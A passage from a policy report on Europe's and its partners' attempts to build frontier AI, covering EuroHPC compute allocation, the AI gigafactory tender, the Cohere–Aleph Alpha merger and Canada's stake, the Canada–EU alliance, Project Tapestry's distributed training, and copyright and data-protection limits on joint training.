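EuroHPC exists to serve many users across Europe. According to Axner, it awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects from December 2021 to January 2026, an average of about 62,000 each. (A node is one computer in the cluster, and EuroHPC's GPU nodes have about four GPUs on average.) EUROPA's award is roughly thirty to fifty times that average. Giving one project ten times as much as EUROPA received would bring it close to Mistral's scale, but EuroHPC would have to turn away hundreds of other projects, each backed by a university or a minister.

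EuroHPC does not control all the computing time on its own machines either. The EU gets a share of each supercomputer's time in proportion to what it paid, and the host country or group of countries keeps the rest. According to Axner's figures, the EU paid 50 percent of the cost of the largest machines, 47 percent for an earlier group and 35 percent for the mid-range ones. A project that wants most of Jupiter's time therefore needs Germany's agreement as well as EuroHPC's. An EDIC could help because its members could pool the national shares that EuroHPC can't allocate.

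The existing machines also have different chips. Some use Nvidia chips of several generations and others use AMD's MI250X. Software tuned for Nvidia chips needs more work before it runs well on AMD's, and ordinary training methods need chips that sit close together on a very fast network. OpenEuroLLM received ten million hours across four supercomputers, which are less useful for one large run than ten million hours on a single machine would be.

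Buying new public supercomputers takes years. EuroHPC opened the tender for LUMI-AI in May 2025 and signed the €387.8 million contract on August 31, 2026, as Hart (2026) reported in *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*. The machine should start in the second half of 2027, more than two years after the tender. Public buyers have to publish their requirements, treat bidders equally and defend their choice if a losing bidder complains. These rules protect taxpayers from favouritism, but private companies do not have to follow them. At Stanford HAI's estimated growth rate, the world's AI compute increases about elevenfold in two years, so a public machine with an impressive specification may be ordinary by the time it starts running.

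EU state aid law adds another constraint. The EU's treaties forbid member states to give a company an advantage that distorts competition, unless the Commission approves it or an exemption applies. Free computing time is such an advantage. If France gave Mistral a year on a public supercomputer, a German or Italian competitor could challenge the decision. Independent research generally falls outside these rules when a non-profit body does it and publishes the results openly, which is a good reason for EFAI to be a non-profit laboratory. The rules are also another reason why EFAI's licences matter, because the more exclusive the rights its spin-off companies receive, the more the public computing time looks like aid to those companies.

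### The delayed gigafactories

The EU's main answer to the shortage of large clusters is the "AI gigafactory", a data centre big enough to train the largest models. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025. Science|Business reported a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

Officials then expected to open the formal competition in early 2026, according to an official statement that Commersant reprinted. It opened on July 30, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported. By then the plan had changed from four large sites to seven, most of them potentially smaller. Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro* gives the sizes as 25,000 to 75,000 chips for four sites and 40,000 to 100,000 for the other three. The total could exceed the original 400,000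 chips, but they would be spread across more sites.

Politics probably helped the number of sites grow. Each bid needs the backing of at least one national government, and ten governments were already supporting bids in July. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain wanted the larger sites, while Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland competed for the smaller ones. Eighteen states have signed an agreement to buy jointly, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. A single site with 500,000 chips would be better for training a frontier model, but getting eighteen governments to pay for it would be much harder.

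Bids were due on November 12, 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. The Commission plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and they will have 18 months to build, so the first sites may not be finished until the second half of 2028.

Part of the planned funding is not yet secured. Public funds are supposed to provide up to €10 billion, half from the EU and half from member states, and private investors at least €20 billion. But the EU has only €1 billion of its €5 billion available. Antena 3, citing Politico, reported that a senior Commission official acknowledged in July that the other €4 billion depends on negotiations over the next long-term EU budget. EuroHPC, which runs the competition, has made firm commitments only for the first phase of construction. The second phase would multiply chip capacity by 2.5 to 3.

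In late November Fakti.bg, citing the news site Reporter, described the whole plan as at a standstill. Three participants in the application process said early enthusiasm had turned to doubt that enough companies would rent the chips to train models. Public money covers only the chips, not the buildings, networks, staff or electricity. If chips made up two-thirds of a site's cost, a 34 percent subsidy on them would cover about 23 percent of the total. Another complaint is that the rules require operators to split capacity equally between training and running models, when current demand is closer to 30 percent training and 70 percent running.

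"Standstill" is too strong, since the July timetable never had construction starting before 2027. The complaint about demand is more serious, though the Commission official replied that existing public infrastructure is already saturated. Both sides may be right, because EuroHPC gives away much of its computing time and a gigafactory would have to charge. Researchers will queue for a free supercomputer, but a company that can already rent from Amazon or Microsoft has little reason to wait for a European site that may cost more.

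A joint frontier laboratory would solve part of this demand problem, since it could rent an entire gigafactory for training. But the European Commission describes the sites as "private-led", so the laboratory would need money for the rent. EFAI's private pledge averages €160 million a year, some of it in kind.

### New directions, or a way around the frontier

EFAI's founders want to work on world models, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research rather than build a better chatbot. A world model predicts how a physical scene will change after an action, for example what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls out the bottom one.

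They mainly argue that Europe can't win by copying American companies. If those companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on large language models, a European laboratory with a billion euros will produce weaker models, and later. But a new method might be cheap to discover and valuable to own. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, made the same argument when it announced its own programme in December 2025. According to Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI*, SPRIND aims to leapfrog "to the next frontier".

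There is also a case for doing such work in a public laboratory, because it needs more chips than a university team can get and its commercial results are too distant for most investors. CFG adds that a non-profit laboratory avoids the pressure to "release or perish" and could concentrate on making models reliable, which would matter to hospitals, factories and armies. Once an idea works, private companies could take it over.

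This is a sensible case for a research institute but a weaker plan for catching up. New methods still need testing at scale, because many ideas that work in small models stop helping in large ones. American laboratories are also working on world models and scientific tools, with far more chips, and could adopt an openly published European discovery within weeks. Europe helped invent a good deal of modern AI without producing a frontier developer. A laboratory that produces more ideas would not change that unless someone in Europe could also afford to develop them.

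Time is a further difficulty. CFG cites an estimate that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, and another that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one from 2027. EFAI has about a billion euros for five years. If the leapfrog takes until 2032, Europe will have spent those years buying models from the companies it hoped to overtake. The European Commission reports that experts who advised its AI Office thought the next one or two years could be decisive. They also stressed that private investment drives frontier development, and that Europe should begin by removing the barriers to such investment.

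The German science media centre asked Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) about a separate deal between Berlin and Nvidia, which the government announced on October 19 and which reportedly involves an investment of several hundred million euros. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, they call the deal sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software, and they see Europe's best chance of catching up in specific applications. Companies at the Paris summit seemed to agree. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) lists plans by BMW, Siemens and Mistral for models that design and test vehicles. Mistral, the European company closest to the frontier, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, also promised new computing capacity for "cutting-edge AI models". Their project is separate from EFAI,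 the new laboratory to which governments are offering computing capacity.

During the June suspension of Anthropic's models, European banks and hospitals needed a general-purpose model that worked that week, and none of EFAI's research would have helped them. EUROPA might eventually give them a weaker one, but it has an eighth to a fifteenth of the computing time that the seven states are considering for EFAI. The states could change that balance. EFAI's director, who has not yet been appointed, will choose the first programmes in 2027 and could put 70 million hours into a single large open model. But the founders have described a laboratory that divides its hours among many teams, and the researchers on its advisory committee will have their own ideas to test.

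## Cohere, Aleph Alpha and the Canada–EU partnership

Companies can also pool resources across borders by merging, and two AI developers, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, are close to doing so. Both governments support the deal, and in October 2026 Canada promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. But Cohere mostly sells smaller models to businesses, and it competes with France's Mistral for many of the same customers. The day after Canada announced its investment, Canada and the EU agreed to share supercomputers, a much smaller commitment than building a model together.

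### The merger

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced on April 24, 2026 that they planned to combine. Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, makes language models for companies and governments. Aleph Alpha was founded in Heidelberg the same year, and German politicians once hoped it would compete with the American AI labs. By 2026 it had stepped back from frontier models and mostly helped customers install AI, according to Marchandon in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*.

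The companies called the deal a merger, but a person familiar with it said that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*. The same person said that Cohere would stay majority Canadian-owned and keep its intellectual property in Canada. The companies did not publish the terms, but Cohere's shareholders would hold about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent, according to Claw Times' *Cohere acquires Aleph Alpha*, which cites The Next Web. Press reports valued the combined company at about US$20 billion, including money from Cohere's next funding round, according to Observer's *Aidan Gomez’s Cohere Acquires Germany’s Aleph Alpha in Sovereign A.I. Push* (2026). Investors had valued Cohere at $7 billion the year before.

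A tenth of Cohere is a high price for a company with Aleph Alpha's sales. Marchandon reports that Aleph Alpha had revenue of less than €1 million in 2023, the latest year with public accounts, while Cohere reported $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025. Cohere probably wanted Aleph Alpha's roughly 200 employees, its relationships with German public agencies, and the backing of its rich shareholder, the Schwarz Group. Schwarz committed €500 million to Cohere's funding round in what Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026) calls "structured financing". It also wants Cohere's models to run on its own cloud service, STACKIT. Schwarz is therefore an investor in Cohere and a supplier to it, as well as a founder of the EFAI laboratory.

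In April, the plan was for Toronto to have the global headquarters and Germany a European one. When the companies signed a binding agreement on September 16, they promised dual headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. The deal needs the German government's approval, which may explain the change. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, would become Cohere's chief operating officer, and Aleph Alpha co-founder Samuel Weinbach would run research. Cohere and Aleph Alpha (2026) also promised "safeguards and oversight mechanisms" for both countries, without describing them.

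The companies expected to complete the merger before the end of 2026. On October 29 it was in its final stages but had not closed, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*.

Canada and Germany had been working more closely on AI since December 2025, when they announced a Digital Alliance. Its possible subjects included computing infrastructure, safety, and the development of "generative and frontier AI", according to the AI Governance Tracker. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reports that the digital ministers, Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration of intent in Munich on February 14. Wildberger has praised the merger, but Germany's government is not among the investors that Cohere named in October.

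### What Canada receives for C$1.6 billion

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the investment in Montreal on October 29. Canada will pay it in stages through the state-owned Canada Development Investment Corporation. Solomon declined to give the terms of each stage but told BetaKit that "jobs and revenue targets are key". The stake is probably the largest the Canadian government has ever agreed to buy in a technology company, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*.

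In return, Cohere promised at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada and at least C$1.7 billion of new computing infrastructure by 2030. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that the company must also keep its headquarters and legal incorporation in Canada, pay for research partnerships, and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In March 2025, Canada had already finalised up to C$240 million for a C$725 million project to give Cohere more computing power (Government of Canada, 2025).

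The government has not said what share of Cohere it will own. Cohere (2026) is trying to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (about US$26 billion), so the full C$1.6 billion would buy roughly 4.5 percent at that price. Solomon said the investment gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology", but a stake that size would not give the government control of the company. The promise to stay in Canada is probably worth more to the government than its shareholder votes. Cohere offers customers independence from foreign suppliers, but its other investors include Nvidia, an American company that makes the chips Cohere needs, and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

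None of the commitments Canada publicised sets a standard for the models. If the funding stages depend mainly on jobs and revenue, Cohere could collect all the money by hiring engineers to adapt modest models for banks and ministries, without producing a frontier model. That may still be a good investment for Canadian taxpayers.

### How close Cohere is to the frontier

Cohere's models rank below Mistral Large 4, which is itself far behind the frontier. Goldman (2026) writes in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* that Cohere "has struggled to keep pace" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

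This is partly a choice. Cohere has concentrated on smaller models that it customises for each business, because they are cheaper to run and can work inside a customer's own building. Its statements about the frontier have varied. In April the two companies promised to speed up the development of "next-generation frontier models and systems". In October chief financial officer Francois Chadwick described the goal as "frontier-level enterprise models", which is narrower because a model could match the leaders at searching a bank's documents and still be far behind them in mathematics or long programming tasks. Chief executive Aidan Gomez called Cohere one of very few companies building frontier AI at a global scale, but nothing it has released so far supports that.

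The new money will help but won't close the gap. Mistral borrowed about US$60,000 for each processor at its data centre near Paris. If Cohere paid that much, its C$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion) would buy some 20,000 processors over four years. Meta is spending more than seven times that total on a single data centre in Alberta.

There is still a reasonable case for Cohere's approach. Its customers can run its models on their own computers, including offline ones. Nobody could have switched off a Cohere model running on a Canadian hospital's computers the way Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June. Sean Mullin of Toronto's Munk School, quoted in HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*, doesn't expect Cohere to replace the American giants but thinks Canada and Europe need to have options. A weaker model would be useful as a backup for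 routine work, but much less useful for finding security flaws in a bank's software before an attacker with a better model finds them.

### Why Cohere and Mistral remain separate

Cohere and Mistral sell nearly the same thing, an alternative to American AI that governments and regulated industries can run themselves. Both are also raising money to train general-purpose models. If they merged, they could pay for each training run once instead of twice.

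| | Cohere with Aleph Alpha | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | C$35.7 billion (about US$26 billion) | more than €21 billion (about US$24 billion) |
| Latest funding round | up to C$7 billion, October 2026 | €3 billion, September 2026 |
| Main industrial investor | Schwarz Group, Germany | ASML, the Netherlands |
| Government support | Canada as shareholder, Germany politically | France and Germany, through work for public agencies |
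| Recent computing plans | C$1.7 billion in Canada by 2030 | US$1.4 billion in Sweden, plus 13,800 GPUs near Paris |

The two companies' latest funding rounds total about US$8.5 billion. At $60,000 each, that would buy around 140,000 processors, more than the EU plans for its largest gigafactory. The companies must also pay for salaries and electricity, so they could buy fewer than that, but a merged company could afford training runs that neither can alone.

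Neither company has announced such a merger, probably mainly because of their ties to governments. Canada has spent over a year promoting Cohere. Industry minister Mélanie Joly promised in 2025 to make it "a Canadian champion", and a government plan from June 2026 aims to create more "national champions" by buying stakes in AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026). BetaKit's *Cohere to open third Canadian office in Ottawa* reports that Cohere also has a contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, and is working with the French defence company Thales on AI for the Canadian Armed Forces. Moving the head office to Paris in a merger would break Cohere's promise to Canada, while keeping it in Toronto would make France's best-known AI company Canadian.

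A company can also lose access to public support if it has a foreign owner. Once Cohere owns Aleph Alpha, the German company could no longer lead a bid in a competition like the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which was open only to companies under EU control. Mistral would also lose its eligibility if it merged into a Canadian-controlled company. European governments have a good reason for such rules, because they don't want to pay for a model that a foreign owner can take away. But the rules also put at a disadvantage the cross-border companies that might have enough money to compete.

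Aleph Alpha was easier for Cohere to absorb than Mistral would be. It was small and had already stopped trying to build frontier models, so it was clear which company would be in charge. Cohere and Mistral are worth about the same, and each has its own founders, research plans and data centres. Their investors also have different interests. Schwarz wants customers for its cloud service, while ASML, which led a $2 billion investment in Mistral in 2025, has a deal to use Mistral's AI in its products and research.

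Germany supports both Cohere and Mistral. Besides backing the Cohere deal, it planned with France to sign a binding agreement with Mistral and the German software company SAP by mid-2026, for AI in public administration. According to BMDS, the German digital ministry, a board chaired by ministers from both countries would direct the work. Supporting both companies is sensible for a government that wants to avoid depending on one supplier, and a merger would remove one of its two choices. But Germany's contracts and political support also help keep two competing developers in business.

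Mistral has mostly looked for partners among European industrial companies. Its projects with BMW, Siemens and ASML were part of a wider pledge by European companies at the Paris summit in December 2026. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) reports that the companies' projects could generate up to €150 billion a year. These partners bring money, data and customers, and none would insist on running Mistral's research.

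An American company with far more chips may also be able to offer Mistral more than another middle-power company could. In April, BetaKit mentioned reports that Mistral had explored a three-way partnership with Elon Musk's xAI and the American coding company Cursor. Mistral has since stayed independent and raised €3 billion, but a government planning a joint model around it would still have to consider that it could get a better offer from an American company.

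### What Canada and the EU agreed in Montreal

The Canada–EU summit ended on October 30, 2026 with a joint statement launching an "Alliance for the Future", which covers defence, minerals, energy and trade as well as AI. In the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), the leaders promise to work together on the technologies behind AI, "from trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure to data, models, software" and other areas.

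The most concrete AI measure was Canada's entry into EuroHPC as the 39th participating country, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on Germany's Jupiter, which ranks fifth among the world's supercomputers, while Canada's fastest ranks 95th. They will also be able to use the gigafactories once those are built. Canada is building its own public AI supercomputer for C$890 million, and Solomon said the machine could eventually join the European network, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

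Canada and the EU also finished the main negotiations on a digital trade agreement. The agreement should make it easier and legally safer for companies to move data across the Atlantic, which would help a laboratory with staff in both Toronto and Berlin. About 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, so the two sides are taking first steps towards a direct data cable.

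Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that combining European supercomputers with Canada's AI industry would let the partners develop highly competitive AI systems, according to LB.ua's *Канада приєднається до мережі суперкомп'ютерів Євросоюзу* (2026). But the measures listed by BetaKit and by The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* include no jointly funded frontier model, shared laboratory or training budget. The closest thing to a shared model came earlier, in December 2025, when the two sides agreed only to explore advanced models for the public good, in areas such as extreme weather, according to Avaz's *Evropska unija i Kanada jačaju svoje digitalno partnerstvo*.

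EuroHPC time will be useful to Canadian universities and start-ups, but it is unlikely to make Cohere a frontier developer, because the network divides its machines among thousands of projects. Membership doesn't guarantee access to the EU's larger prizes either. Britain also belongs to EuroHPC, but its developers could not enter the Grand Challenge. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called shared computing one of the most obvious short-term ways for middle powers to cooperate on AI, but said that so far it does not reduce their dependence on the United States.

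### The resistance to closer ties

Von der Leyen had suggested in September that Canada become an "associate member" of the EU, a status just short of full membership. Some member states objected, and Germany reportedly led the effort to remove the phrase from the summit's text, according to Anews' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense* (2026). The joint statement does not use the phrase, and the leaders instead promised an "ever-closer association", which they agreed to define by the 2027 summit. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) nevertheless describes Canada as on its way to becoming the EU's "first Associate Member".

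Germany's objection is weak evidence of how it would treat a joint AI project, since the same government signed the AI declaration with Canada and supported the Cohere merger. It seems to object to stretching the idea of EU membership. A separate agreement among willing countries would avoid that objection. The Defence, Security and Resilience Bank mentioned in the joint statement is a precedent, since Canada is setting it up with only some EU members.

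Opposition within Canada could become a bigger obstacle over time. Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre dismissed the summit as "grand" theatre, and Quebec's premier did not attend, according to AM800 CKLW's *PM Carney, von der Leyen float ‘associate member’ status at Canada-EU summit*. Neither stopped the agreement. But even the payments to Cohere come in stages, and a joint model would need new money for years, which a future Canadian government could refuse to provide.

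US President Donald Trump called the idea of a Canada–EU union "laughable" and "a hostile act", as AFP reported in The Standard. Canada and the EU were already facing American tariffs and territorial threats, and Canada was in trade talks with Washington. Carney replied that the United States would also benefit if Canada had more trading partners.

Trump was reacting to a partnership that did not even include a shared frontier model. A joint laboratory would compete directly with American companies while depending on American chips. Canada would probably be the easiest partner to pressure because it depends heavily on trade with the United States. Washington could threaten new tariffs, or offer to lift old ones and guarantee access to American models if Canada left the project. But the tariffs are one of the main reasons Canada and the EU are working together, and more pressure might strengthen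 their case for building their own model.

For now, Canada spends far more on its own company, Cohere, than on shared European programmes. It pays €99.3 million over four years to take part in Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that helps to fund EuroHPC. It has committed about €1 billion to Cohere, ten times as much, and that commitment comes with jobs and a head office in Canada. A joint laboratory would need contributions closer to €1 billion, perhaps every year, and many of the jobs would be in Munich or Paris.

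## Project Tapestry and training one model across many countries

A joint laboratory needs a site, and the countries that don't host it lose most of the jobs and some of the control. Project Tapestry aims to avoid choosing a site. Each member would train at home and combine its work with the others' by exchanging model weights over ordinary networks. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations in which IBM staff hold several leading roles, launched the project in April 2026. The project relies on distributed training, which now works for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but no published run has come near the frontier. Keeping data at home does not exempt the finished model from copyright and privacy law.

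### The Paris workshop and what followed

About 30 researchers and technical leaders met in Paris on May 7 and 8 to plan Project Tapestry. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* lists people from the French research institute Inria, the Swiss university EPFL, Japan's economy ministry and BharatGen, India's government-backed model programme. It also lists people from Nvidia, AMD, the US government's Argonne National Laboratory and the team behind the Chinese GLM models. Tapestry is therefore more a global open-source effort than a coalition of middle powers.

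Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the company AMI Labs, is the Alliance's chief science advisor. He told the workshop that AI is becoming infrastructure, and that infrastructure tends to become open over time. The chief architect is Christopher Nguyen, who runs the company Aitomatic.

Nguyen calls the design "N+1", for one shared base model and many national or industrial versions. Each member receives the base, continues training it on its own data, and sends back the weight changes. Reviewers decide which changes to merge into the next base. Members could also publish their data, let the consortium train on it without passing it on, or use it only in their own version. Nguyen wants to protect members "through the architecture and not just policy". A member that holds the weights can keep running the model after a dispute with the others, provided it has the chips.

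The workshop produced a design and a list of gaps. The Alliance has since filled one gap and started work on the others.

| Missing in May 2026 | Latest position |
|---|---|
| A training demonstration | Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by September 1 |
| A base model | A small one, due by the end of 2026 |
| Money and chips | No published budget |
| Legal form | A US non-profit whose application for tax exemption is pending |
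| Governance | A planned board of major contributors, and provisional working groups |

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports several problems from the September demonstration. Halving the number of merges while holding the total amount of training constant made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Training on Indian and Vietnamese cultural material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

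The project's member list includes no government from NATO, the EU or the Five Eyes. The most prominent participants are BharatGen and Australia's Monash University. Vietnam's leaders met the organisers in New York in September. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) reports that the talks "affirmed an intention" to work together on a Vietnamese model. The roadmap schedules a frontier-scale effort for summer 2027 or later, if the project has enough compute, data and capital by then. That date is unrealistic without a large government contribution.

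### How distributed training works

Ordinary training already uses thousands of chips in parallel. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through its own batch of text and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then average their changes before taking the next step. The network inside a data centre is fast enough for this, but if the groups were split between Mumbai and Melbourne, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for each other's changes to arrive.

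Most distributed systems now build on DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind in which sites exchange their work much less often. Every site starts with the same weights, *w*. Site *i* then trains alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 30 or 1,000, and ends up with slightly different weights. It sends only the difference, Δᵢ, to a coordinator, which merges the differences:

new *w* = *w* + η × (p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + …)

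Here pᵢ is the share of the text that site *i* processed, and η sets how far the shared model moves. Most versions also add momentum, a fraction of the previous round's movement. The coordinator sends the new weights to all sites to begin the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.56 in India and 0.52 in Australia. If both sites processed the same amount of text and η is 0.7, the merged value is 0.528. If India processed three-quarters of the text, the merged value is 0.535. The country with the most chips therefore has the most influence on the model, unless the members agree to weight the sites' contributions differently for political reasons.

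Bandwidth is no longer a good reason to think a joint model impossible, because this method needs far less of it than ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation in which eight data centres needed 198 gigabits per second for ordinary training and 0.84 for the newest version of DiLoCo. A trillion-parameter model, about the size of Mistral Large 4, occupies roughly 2 terabytes, which a 5-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 53 minutes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing updates by a factor of more than 146, and at that rate the same link would need less than a minute.

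The loss of speed and quality is harder to estimate. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to what European governments would have to do. They trained one small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on public supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. The machines had different chips, separate queues and no shared file system. A coordinator assigned blocks of text to each site and reclaimed them if the site went offline, so no text was lost or used twice.

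The system worked, but the model was worse than the same model trained in one place. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 (lower is better). Training was also slower in an earlier run on the Dutch and Finnish supercomputers, which took almost 20 hours, more than three times as long as the less than six hours it took on the Dutch one alone.

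Better tuning would recover some of that. At first the faster site sat idle for 75 percent of each round, and giving it more work per step cut this to 8 percent. Each exchange, including saving the model, took about 110 seconds however long the sites had trained, so exchanges took up 32 percent of the time when they happened every 100 steps and 3 percent when they happened every 2,000. But Tapestry's result suggests that merging less often makes the model worse, so a consortium can't simply choose the schedule with the fewest exchanges.

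Google's results are more encouraging. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion parameters, and that a run mixing two generations of Google's chips did about as well as a fully synchronised one. But Google was the only owner involved, and it used one software system and its own network. The supercomputer centres had none of these advantages, and neither would a group of governments.

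### How far the demonstrations are from the frontier

The largest published training run over the ordinary internet is Covenant-72B. Up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Anyone could join, so the system tested whether each contributor's update improved the model before accepting it. Governments that don't fully trust one another's data could use the same check.

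Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, relied more on ordinary hardware, using 330 nodes that were mostly consumer graphics cards. Each node held only one slice of the model, so no participant ever had all the weights.

The training compute figures in the table are estimates based on the same rule of thumb used for EUROPA. The table includes Meta's Llama 3 405B, a frontier model in 2024, for comparison.

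| Run | Parameters | Sites | Operations | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | approved contributors on the internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | not reported |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 | chips training 94.5% of the time |
| Google, April 2026 | 12 billion | 4 US regions | not published | over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
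| Pluralis-8B (Agora), July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of a centralised run's |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 405 billion | one cluster of 16,384 H100s | 3.8 × 10^25 | 419 interruptions in 54 days |

Training Covenant-72B took about 1/80 of the compute used for Llama 3 405B and 1/210 of California's threshold for a frontier model. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6 percent in the same comparison. Consilience's first checkpoint scored 24.2 percent, about the same as random guessing.

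This gap is mostly due to the number of chips. Covenant's contributors had around 160 processors at peak, while Mistral used 3,800 of the same generation for Large 4. Distributed training could help EFAI combine computing time from Finland, Italy and Germany without waiting for a gigafactory, but it can't increase the total its members have. Two machines with 5,000 GPUs each do the work of 10,000 GPUs at best, and considerably less if one keeps waiting for the other.

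DiLoCo also requires every site to hold a complete copy of the model. The smallest members don't have enough memory for this, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. Agora avoids both problems by giving each site only a slice of the model, but a member that leaves can't use its slice on its own.

### Copyright and personal data

Governments often hold data that commercial laboratories lack, such as court records, health records and national archives, and they are reluctant to send it abroad. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI site, concludes that this reluctance need not be an obstacle. It cites a collaboration between GENCI, France's supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol, in which each side would keep its data in its own country. This arrangement would settle where the data is stored, but not whether a member may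 train on it at all or how the law treats the resulting weights.

Copyright rules differ a great deal among the likely partners.

| | A company training a commercial model | A public research body |
|---|---|---|
| EU | may copy text it can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out | may copy it for scientific research, even if the owner has opted out |
| Britain | needs a licence | may copy it for non-commercial research |
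| Japan | may copy it, unless this unreasonably harms the owner | the same |
| Canada | has no specific exception and must rely on "fair dealing" | the same, with a better case if the purpose is research |

The EU's rules come from its 2019 copyright directive, and Japan's from a 2018 change to its copyright act. In December 2024, Britain's government proposed an exception like the EU's, but authors and musicians fought it. In Canada, news publishers are suing OpenAI, and the courts have not yet settled whether fair dealing covers training.

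The form of a joint project therefore affects which data it can train on. A company runs EUROPA, so the project must respect opt-outs. EFAI, a non-profit laboratory, could probably use the research exception unless a company that controls it gets preferential access to the results. EFAI would need to be careful about this because it hopes to spin off start-ups.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data and restricts sending it outside the European Economic Area. Transfers are easiest to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. Canada's approval covers only organisations subject to its federal private-sector privacy law, so a public university in Toronto may fall outside it. Australia has no such approval, so a German hospital sending records to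 Sydney would need contracts and further safeguards.

Training locally avoids most of these transfers, but weights can also reveal data. A model sometimes memorises a name or a passage, and an attacker who sees one site's update may be able to recover parts of that site's training data. The EU's data protection board advised in December 2024 that regulators should not assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site lists a provisional group working on leaks from model updates and on methods such as differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's record has much effect, but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

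### One newspaper, two countries

Suppose a company runs a joint project with sites in Munich and Tokyo. A German newspaper has put its archive online with a machine-readable notice that forbids AI training. The Munich site has to leave the archive out of its training data. The Tokyo site can probably use it under Japanese law, as long as the newspaper does not already sell the archive as a dataset for AI training.

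Both sites train for a round and send their updates. Merging the updates produces one set of weights, all influenced by the archive. Munich starts its next round from those weights, although it never copied an article. If the newspaper complains a day later, the coordinator can subtract Tokyo's update and repeat the round. After a hundred rounds this no longer works, because every later update, including Munich's, started from weights that the archive had already changed. Tapestry's architects plan to keep a history of contributions so that they can reverse individual ones, but reliably removing the archive would mean retraining from the point where it was first used.

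If the partners release the model in Germany, the EU's AI Act requires its developer to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, and the act's preamble extends this to models trained elsewhere. German copyright law might also apply to the weights themselves. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics, which the court treated as copies inside the model. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures it had learned from. Both were first-instance rulings on different facts, but courts in different countries could disagree in a similar way about the weights of a joint model.

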